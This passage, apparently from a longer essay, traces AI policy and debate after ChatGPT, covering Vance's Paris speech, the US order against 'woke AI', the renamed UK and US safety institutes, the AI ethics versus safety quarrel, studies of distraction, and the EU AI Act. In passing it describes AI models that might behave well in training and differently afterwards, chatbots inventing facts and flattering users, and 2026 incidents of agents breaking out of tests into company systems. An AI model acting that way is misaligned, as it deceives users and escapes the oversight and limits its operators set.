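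More training could also replace one fault with another. Alexander assumed that OpenAI wanted helpful, true and inoffensive answers, and these goals sometimes conflict. The goal of helpfulness led ChatGPT to invent facts, and the goal of inoffensiveness presumably led it to avoid saying that men are taller than women on average. Punishing unhelpful answers may produce more false ones, and punishing false answers may produce more offensive ones. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter users, was a later example of the same problem.

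He worried most that a sufficiently clever system might understand that it was in training, behave well while people were watching, and do what it liked afterwards. ChatGPT was nowhere near clever enough to do this, so its failures were not evidence that it would happen. But they did refute the old argument that programmers need not worry because an AI does only what they program it to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* makes a similar case about superintelligence and cites OpenAI's Superalignment announcement in support.

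Alexander concluded that people who wanted less racist AI now and people who feared being killed by AI in twenty years should join forces, because neither group would get what it wanted until companies could control their models. People who wanted a less "woke" chatbot needed companies to have that control too. Musk's company xAI later built such a chatbot, Grok. In July 2025, after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler and the company apologised.

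Alexander's essay could have persuaded critics of ChatGPT to support alignment research, but it seems to have had little effect on the political argument, in which people increasingly used "safety" to mean the chatbot's refusals.

### Vance in Paris

By February 2025 this argument had reached the White House. Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began by saying that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and later said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

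Most of his reasons were economic. He argued that excessive regulation could kill a new industry, and that large companies that asked for safety rules might be trying to protect themselves from competitors. He complained about the cost of European privacy law and said that AI needed reliable power stations and chip factories. He also promised to keep American AI free from ideological bias, and recalled image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He spent about one minute of the fifteen-minute speech on biased AI.

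Vance conceded that "all concerns about safety" would not "go out the window", and he promised to stop hostile governments from acquiring dangerous AI capabilities. He did not mention extinction, loss of control or biological weapons. He may have thought AI safety was mostly about censorship, but he could equally have known about the catastrophic risks and considered them remote, or less important than American growth.

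Vance's supporters liked both parts of his argument. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised him for rejecting risk-averse European regulation that limited speech. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The Chamber had its own interest in lighter regulation, regardless of how ChatGPT responded to requests about fossil fuels.

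### The order against "woke AI"

The complaint about chatbots became federal policy on 23 July 2025, when Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He had already called for AI free from ideological bias in an order of January 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319*. The July order applies to language models that federal agencies buy. In it, Trump said that the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market.

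Agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under ideological neutrality, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the instructions, specifications or tests that shape its model. If an agency cancels a contract over a violation the company failed to correct, the company pays to remove the system. Agencies can make exceptions for national security.

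Much of this is compatible with alignment as Christiano defined it. He particularly wanted to train systems to be honest, and a developer can promise that its model will be truthful or neutral only if it can control the model. But the order makes some of the choices that he wanted to leave to developers and customers. It names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as the chief ideology to avoid, and counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. Whether a model is partisan when it uses those concepts is politically disputed.

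The order's best-known example also supports Alexander's interpretation better than Trump's. Google's Gemini had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and Trump said this happened because its developer had trained it to put diversity before accuracy. Google said in February 2024 that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had also become more cautious than intended. Google had an obvious reason to call this an accident, but it is hard to believe that anyone there wanted black Vikings. The company had made a political choice, and the model applied it where the company did not want it to.

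In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued agency guidance that relied largely on vendor disclosure. That month Trump also signed an order against state AI laws, partly on the grounds that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. By then he was using the complaint about biased chatbots to oppose regulation in general.

### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

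Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

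The press made the change sound larger. McKeon (2025), in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, implied that the institute had been concentrating on those subjects, whereas Kyle told Parliament that they had never been central. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported a significant change of approach, but he also listed the institute's original concerns as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control of a superintelligence, both of which Kyle kept. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics who feared that the institute was turning from safety toward national security, among them Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The critics had lost something, because an institute with "Safety" in its name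 might one day have taken up bias, and Kyle had now ruled that out.

Kyle (2025) justified the new name in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that it matched what the public expected of such an institute, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. The timing also suggests American influence. Although a government is unlikely to plan such a change in three days, British ministers already knew what Trump's administration thought of AI safety.

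The American change followed on 3 June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the statement also gave the centre the job of testing models for national security risks.

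| Subject | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Priority | Priority |
| Cyberattacks | Priority | Priority |
| Danger from the models themselves | A possibility Britain must not ignore | Covert malicious behaviour, in adversaries' systems only |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New criminal misuse team | Not mentioned |
| Bias and free speech | Outside the institute's focus | "Censorship" given as a reason for reform |
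| Resisting foreign regulation | Not mentioned | Part of the centre's job |

Both governments kept the risk of people using AI to cause mass casualties among their concerns, but they differed on the risk that systems might escape human control. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle cites the international safety report led by Yoshua Bengio, which warned that danger might come from the models as well as from the people misusing them. Lutnick's centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the risk from a system that pursues its own aims is hard to demonstrate before such a system exists.

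Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed in Washington. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition. There is evidence for both views, since the list of weapons supports MacKenzie's and the lack of any mention of loss of control supports Carvao's.

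The British institute's later behaviour fits Kyle's claim of continuity. In July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. The main addition to its work was the criminal misuse team, which deals with serious crimes that are mostly not catastrophic. If public expectations diverted the institute from extreme risks at all, it was to work on fraud and child abuse rather than on making chatbots polite.

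### Confusion or opposition

Christiano was right that people would confuse safety with corporate policy, though this hurt the reputation of the word "safety" rather than "alignment". Neither Vance's speech nor the order against "woke AI" contains the word "alignment", and Sacks also spoke of safety. OpenAI probably contributed to this, since it had come to use "safety" more than "alignment" on its website. "Alignment" may have escaped the same damage because it remained a specialists' term.

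It is harder to show that the confusion changed policy. An official who could not tell weapons testing from content moderation would presumably have wanted to abolish both. Kyle explicitly separated them. Lutnick blurred them when he complained about censorship, but he kept the testing for biological and chemical weapons. Both men seem to have thought "safety" was a bad name for work they still wanted.

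Opponents of regulation had reasons that didn't depend on misunderstanding alignment. Even if Vance had fully accepted Christiano's distinction, he could still have argued that safety rules protect large companies and slow American growth. Biased chatbots gave him another argument and more supporters, people who cared about free speech but had no strong opinion on industrial policy. That probably made "AI safety" less popular among conservatives, but the size of the effect can't be estimated without polling that separates the two motives.

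Musk is a counterexample to the fear that users annoyed by chatbots would stop caring about catastrophe. He attacked ChatGPT's politics in December 2022 and signed the pause letter in March 2023. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) noted that his April announcement came only weeks after he had called for a pause in AI development. His commercial interests make his motives hard to judge, but in public he treated a chatbot trained to lie as another reason to fear advanced AI.

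## The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

The pause letter that Elon Musk signed cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* among the research behind its warnings. Within days, the researchers who wrote the paper publicly rejected the letter. Their reply opened a bitter public argument between AI ethics and AI safety, but the disagreement and some of the ill feeling predated ChatGPT.

### Before ChatGPT

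In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and was known for helping to show that facial recognition is less accurate for women and people of colour. She and her co-authors had just written what became *Stochastic Parrots*, on the risks of large language models, which MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) described as key to the company's business. Google asked her to withdraw the paper, according to Kahn's *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this* (2020). She could instead remove the names of Google employees, according to *Timnit Gebru*, a profile by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. On 2 December she announced that Google had forced her out.

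Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". Mind Matters' *Google's Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020) reported his comment and said more than 4,500 people had signed an open letter demanding transparency. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper and helped lead the same group, also lost her job. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* said Google had fired the two women "or declared" them to have resigned.

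This dispute was with an employer, not with AI safety researchers, but it gave ethics researchers a lasting reason to distrust companies that talked about responsible AI. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a paper about the conflict between AI ethics and AI safety, lists among ethics researchers' grievances that companies had fired people for pointing out present harms and were now investing heavily in alignment.

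The worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms also came before ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces it to a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh published an article on bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published three months before ChatGPT, complained that stories about superintelligence might distract the public from more pressing issues. On the other side, Scott Alexander was already arguing in 2021 that critics dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI without good arguments.

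Public attention therefore did not create the disagreement. Emily Bender, Gebru's co-author, went further, calling talk of a "schism" ahistorical in the title of a 2023 essay. Only a group that was once united can have a schism, and AI ethics and AI safety developed in different disciplines. If she is right, the attention in 2023 made two separate fields compete for the same audience.

### The critics of 2023

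The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023), which Gebru founded after leaving Google, published the reply to the pause letter on 31 March. Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had recommended themselves in 2021. But they thought hype about imaginary "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data, filling the world with synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the distant future, and called it a dangerous ideology.

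Gebru and her co-authors wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants facing automated border controls.

The reply's claim that the letter addressed none of the present harms was overstated, since the letter asked for watermarks and for liability when AI causes harm. The two documents were much closer on regulation than their tone suggests. They differed over whether very capable AI would be dangerous in itself and over whose warnings the public should listen to. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

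Each new warning about extinction drew more criticism. In May Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should recognise science fiction presented as science and focus on today's problems. The day after the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued more carefully that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that the world already faced a pandemic, a war that made nuclear conflict an imminent threat, and climate change. It added that if the signatories believed current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

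This point was awkward for the executives, but less so for the academics who had signed, because they had no data centres to shut down. A danger ten years away can still be urgent if preventing it would take that long.

In June the journal *Nature* joined in with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main complaints in the editorial. One was that talk of doomsday encourages a race between nations and so helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. The other was that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

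The argument about company interests is weaker than it looks, because companies also used the opposite argument. Nick Clegg, then in charge of Meta's global affairs, wanted full attention on current problems and was sceptical of speculative predictions. A company that sells chatbots may like people to think its technology is immensely powerful, or it may prefer them not to think about catastrophe at all, but neither preference is evidence of whether catastrophe is likely.

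Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most hostile critique. DAIR's *TESCREAL* explains the acronym they coined in 2023 for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism, which tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources, has supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its researchers. Gebru and Torres argue that the ideas motivating the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes from that tradition survive among the people building such AI, who use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

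This history, if accurate, is relevant to whether the public should trust these groups to decide which risks matter, but it can't show whether an advanced system would escape control. People in AI safety also object that the acronym lumps together communities with distinct ideas. Yet Gebru and Torres end with advice that someone who fears extinction could also give. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can have safety protocols, instead of attempting an all-knowing machine.

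The quarrel also took up some of the critics' time. According to TIME, DAIR's work had covered both the industry's badly paid workers and the ideological roots of the people trying to build general intelligence.

### The safety side's answers

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, answered *Nature* twice, first with the historian Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and then alone in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). In the second paper, he relies on the risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in every ten million flights. Price takes this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. Paul Christiano's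 estimate of a 10–20% chance of an irreversible catastrophe is at least a million times higher.

So a sceptic must be almost certain that catastrophe won't happen, rather than just think it improbable, when several of the field's leading scientists think it might. Price compares this with a criminal trial, where the prosecution bears the heavier burden of proof because a wrongful conviction does so much harm. He also recalls the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, and its engineers at about 1 in 100.

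One could object that anyone could then demand attention by imagining a sufficiently terrible outcome. Price replies that this would be a problem if the probabilities were tiny, but those claimed for AI are far from tiny. His case therefore depends heavily on the experts who estimate those probabilities. Their estimates are personal judgments, and he accepts that major figures disagree.

Price makes a good case for taking extinction seriously, but the principle does not determine how much attention that risk should get compared with discrimination or fraud, which are certain to occur. It also does not refute *Nature*'s claim about distraction, since a correct warning can still distract people from something else. In response to that claim, he proposes working on both kinds of risk. Governments will have to regulate both, and decisions about today's AI will limit the choices available later.

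Brauner and Chan (2023), both doctoral students working on AI safety, made a similar case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* magazine that August. They argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Stephen Casper had recommended near-term work to his colleagues for a similar reason.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that safety researchers, too, felt insulted by their critics, who called their concerns a fetish or a religion and dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering what such models might become. Some said they had risked mockery and their job prospects by raising the subject. Ethics researchers complained in turn that safety people had called their concerns dumb and gloated over their own press coverage.

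### An argument that works in both directions

The claim that extinction talk is a distraction has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The attention that people and institutions can give to AI's dangers is limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large part of it.
3. Therefore present harms receive less attention than they otherwise would.

A larger share of attention for extinction does not imply less attention for present harms unless the total stays about the same. Suppose that before ChatGPT the public gave 10 units of attention to extinction from AI and 90 to its present harms. If the total then rose to 300 and extinction's share rose to 40%, present harms would get 180 units, twice as many as before.

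That would not prove the critics wrong either. ChatGPT would have drawn attention to AI even if nobody had mentioned extinction. If total attention had still reached 250 units, and extinction had kept its original 10%, present harms would have received 225. In that case, extinction talk took 45 units from present harms, even though attention to them doubled that year. To settle the matter, we would need to know how much of the new attention extinction talk attracted and how much it took from attention that was coming anyway.

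Some kinds of attention are also more limited than others. A newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of sitting days, but a foundation can add a grant programme, and a person worried about one problem can also worry about another.

The complaint that ChatGPT diverted safety work into chatbot misbehaviour is the same argument in reverse. It holds that attention is limited, that rude and biased answers take up much of it, and that catastrophic risk therefore receives less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has complained that small modern problems that obviously would not kill everyone derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Anyone who uses the premise that attention is limited against the other side has to accept that it might apply to their own side too.

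A person who fears extinction from AI can think that working to prevent it also helps with present harms, without thinking that work on present harms helps prevent extinction. If governments halted the development of more powerful AI to prevent extinction, they would also delay many lesser harms. But if companies only corrected one visible fault at a time, they could become more confident about building the next system.

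The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* makes both complaints. It attacks credulous press coverage of extinction risk and argues that alignment research often turns into product development in disguise. Methods such as RLHF train a model to give answers that people like, which is also what a company needs to sell it. The resulting chatbot may sound good but keep the abilities that worried people in the first place. The essay reports that ChatGPT and Claude, when asked to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both invented a shy, studious girl called Mei, so avoiding slurs had not removed the stereotype.

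The essay blames the need for revenue, so it supports the commercial explanation for any drift toward chatbot manners better than the publicity explanation. It also gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to consult ethics researchers. The usual catastrophe scenarios require people to hand important decisions or resources to a machine, and activists and social scientists have studied for years how courts and hospitals do that.

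### Three experiments on distraction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, using samples balanced for ideology and gender. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each of the 10,800 participants took part in only one experiment.

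In each experiment, one group read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated "capability", or how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. The researchers decided that this question might mix two separate judgments, so in the second experiment participants rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they answered all three questions.

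The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings. The adjusted P value corrects for the researchers testing many hypotheses, and a value below 0.05 is significant by the usual convention.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
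| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
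| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem somewhat more plausible but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate risks. Six of the seven estimates for those risks are positive.

The only result that looks like distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate risks in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The third experiment did not reproduce it. Its estimate was +0.11 (P = 0.45), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 and makes a fall of 0.42 very unlikely among Americans. However, half of the second experiment's participants were in the United Kingdom, and no later experiment included UK participants.

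Participants thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the two kinds of risk about equal in impact, which is odd if they took the question literally. Perhaps some people rate a catastrophe without really picturing it.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiments measured what people said just after reading five headlines, not budgets, legislative time or what editors chose to print. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a finance minister has to choose between them. By 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of headlines about extinction, so the experiments tested the effect of a little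 more exposure, not of the whole surge.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also interprets the results as evidence against a simple theory of distraction in individuals, but one that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

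### Grants, searches and followers

In late 2023 Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance who felt closer to the safety side, searched public records for evidence of distraction. Grunewald conceded that each piece of evidence was weak by itself. Swoboda and colleagues rely on the results, which they call suggestive.

Funding gives the most concrete evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Foundations can take months to decide on grants, so some of these may have been decided before the spring, but funding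 for this work did not collapse immediately.

Grunewald also used Google search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms. For ten of them, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to raise searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and to lower searches for copyright and AI ethics. To make these estimates, Grunewald assumed that nothing unmeasured affected both kinds of interest, but admitted that this was not true. Prominent ethics advocates also gained followers on Twitter faster during and after the spring of 2023.

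President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald gave the summit less weight because an international meeting has good reason to choose dangers that cross borders.

Most of this evidence shows that attention to present harms rose or held steady, but it does not rule out that attention would have risen more without the talk of extinction. Similarly, ethics papers kept their share of conference proceedings while safety papers multiplied, but that share might have grown without such talk.

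Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, give another reason to reject the distraction argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear than that doomsday talk fed the boom, as critics had suggested. They acknowledge some trade-offs. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, may help with present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction.

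Worries about AI may also reinforce one another. People who learn a new reason to fear a technology seldom become calmer about the old ones, and a law requiring companies to test and document their models can address quite different fears. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of claims about AI, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction. He now thought the ethics and safety coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

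However, fields that share public attention can also share blame. When American conservatives turned against "safety" because of biased chatbots, they also hurt people working on the risk of biological weapons. AI ethics and AI safety may have harmed each other more by sharing a reputation than by competing for attention.

### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the divide by looking at who writes papers together. They selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using lists of keywords and then a language model. They labelled a paper "pure" if it matched keywords from only one list and "mixed" if it matched both. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed.

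They then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and found that 83.1% were between members of the same camp. If authors had ignored the divide, about half of collaborations would have been within the same camp, judging by the number of ties each camp had.

But 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, meaning that their own papers matched keywords from both lists. The study's percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent only if every collaboration it counted was between authors classed as either safety or ethics, so the calculation must have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a camp. The 83.1% figure therefore describes the separation between the camps and gives little information about the many people who work between them.

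Roytburg and Miller also write in their summary that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the links between the fields. In their detailed results, however, the 5% are the best-connected authors, not papers, and they lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most research networks, so we can learn very little about a quarrel from this result. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

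None of this can show that the divide widened after ChatGPT, because the study reports collaboration only for all six years combined. The same 83.1% could result from a steady divide, from one that grew after 2022, or from one that shrank as newcomers arrived. Testing for a change would require yearly figures, preferably with authors active before 2023 counted separately from newcomers.

Another difficulty is that Roytburg and Miller define safety broadly enough to include much ordinary reliability research. An engineer who makes a robot's controller more robust may never have co-written a paper with a fairness researcher, but that doesn't mean she is part of the argument about extinction.

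### Two camps or a caricature

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes the conflict as "nascent" in 2023 and warns that stereotypes of the two sides could become self-fulfilling. In these stereotypes, ethics people care about social harms, think the hype is unjustified and reject effective altruism. Safety people care about human extinction, treat it as a technical problem and belong to effective altruism. Many people fit neither description, and both groups want companies to behave responsibly and think companies usually don't.

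The paper accepts that the two groups differ, mainly over the probability of AI that nobody can control. Safety researchers expect such AI eventually, while ethics researchers thought the probability negligible for the foreseeable future. Disagreements about money, urgency and regulation largely follow from this difference. Grunewald reached the same view and concluded that the argument about distraction drew attention away from the debate over how large the risks are. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of tests and into real companies' systems, are new evidence about the size of the risks, though they fall far short of showing that extinction is likely.

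Differences in manners made the quarrel worse. Safety researchers who attended ethics conferences asked people directly why they dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI. This was normal in their own community, but their hosts felt interrogated. Feelings ran high enough that the paper omits some references to protect individuals and does not name any of its many advisers.

People on both sides tried to repair relations. They held informal sessions alongside an ethics conference and a safety workshop in 2023, and Stanford hosted a workshop on safety as both a social and a technical problem. Some ethics researchers would support such efforts if safety researchers first acknowledged that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Others rejected the idea that both sides had something to offer.

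Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference sessions and shared benchmarks, such as a test that requires a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. They presented their study to an association founded to bring safe and ethical AI together, and they pointed out that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

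## What governments did while attention was high

While ethics and safety researchers argued about which dangers mattered most, governments began to act on the concerns of both groups. In the second half of 2023, EU negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose AI models, Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park and founded a testing institute, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI. If public attention did more good than harm, these measures are the most likely reason, but they count as a benefit of that attention only if governments would not have taken them without it.

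### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments ignore a subject for years and then suddenly legislate. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington, he described three mostly independent processes. People come to see a condition as a problem, often because of an accident or an alarming statistic. Specialists work out proposals, sometimes long before anyone in power is interested. Politics changes through elections, campaigns and shifts in the public mood. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. It rarely stays open long, because officials decide they have dealt with the problem, leave office or turn to something else.

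Kingdon gave much of the credit for new laws to "policy entrepreneurs", who keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem comes along. He also thought that presidents and other prominent politicians mostly decide which subjects a government takes up, while specialists unknown to the public decide which options it considers. If this applies to ChatGPT, attention would explain why governments acted in 2023, and older work by specialists would explain much of what they did.

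This account is easy to apply too generously, because anyone can find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics in the history of a law that has passed. Documents from before November 2022 and failed attempts at legislation are a better test of it.

### The AI Act before ChatGPT

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The rules depended on what a system was for, so software that screened job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not. The draft had no provision for a general-purpose model that other companies could build into either product.

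More extreme dangers had received even less attention. *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence on the EU, says the philosopher Thomas Metzinger once asked a Commission expert group to draw red lines around artificial general intelligence and AI that people could no longer control, but the group did not take him seriously.

The European Commission received warnings about general-purpose models within four months of proposing the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August. Six days later, researchers from Cambridge and Valencia published *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). They pointed out that if a company adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 for legal or medical decisions, the draft did not make clear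 which of the two would have to meet the requirements. They urged the Commission to deal with this before such models dominated the market. One of the researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, roughly fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur and now chairs the panel of independent scientists that advises the EU on the most capable models.

In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member governments, proposed an article on general-purpose systems. France took over the chair and developed the idea in 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) reports that by May several governments had commented on the article and European Parliament committees were drafting their own versions.

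The institute is best known for its fear of extinction, but that brief surprisingly covered extremist text, bias against Muslims, leaked personal data and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that had told someone to commit suicide. The institute also argued that if developers had no duties, small European companies would have to make American models comply with the law, and might find this impossible. A month later its policy researcher Risto Uuk made a similar case with Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (Shrishak and Uuk (2022), in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*). So a safety organisation and a civil liberties organisation were already arguing together for regulating these models, and chatbot misbehaviour was already part of the argument.

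Member states' ambassadors approved the Council's version of the EU's AI Act on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. It would have applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems too, with the Commission working out how at a later date.

### From a known gap to separate rules

ChatGPT's fame changed the debate over the EU's AI Act first in the European Parliament. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk, which would have put ChatGPT under the same sort of rules as software that screens job applicants. Axel Voss, a conservative member who had himself suggested covering general-purpose AI, objected that the proposal would catch many activities that weren't risky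 at all.

By June, Parliament had replaced this idea with duties for the developers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted by others. Developers would have to show regulators that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. If a model generated text or images, its developer would also have to disclose that AI had produced them and summarise the copyrighted material used in training.

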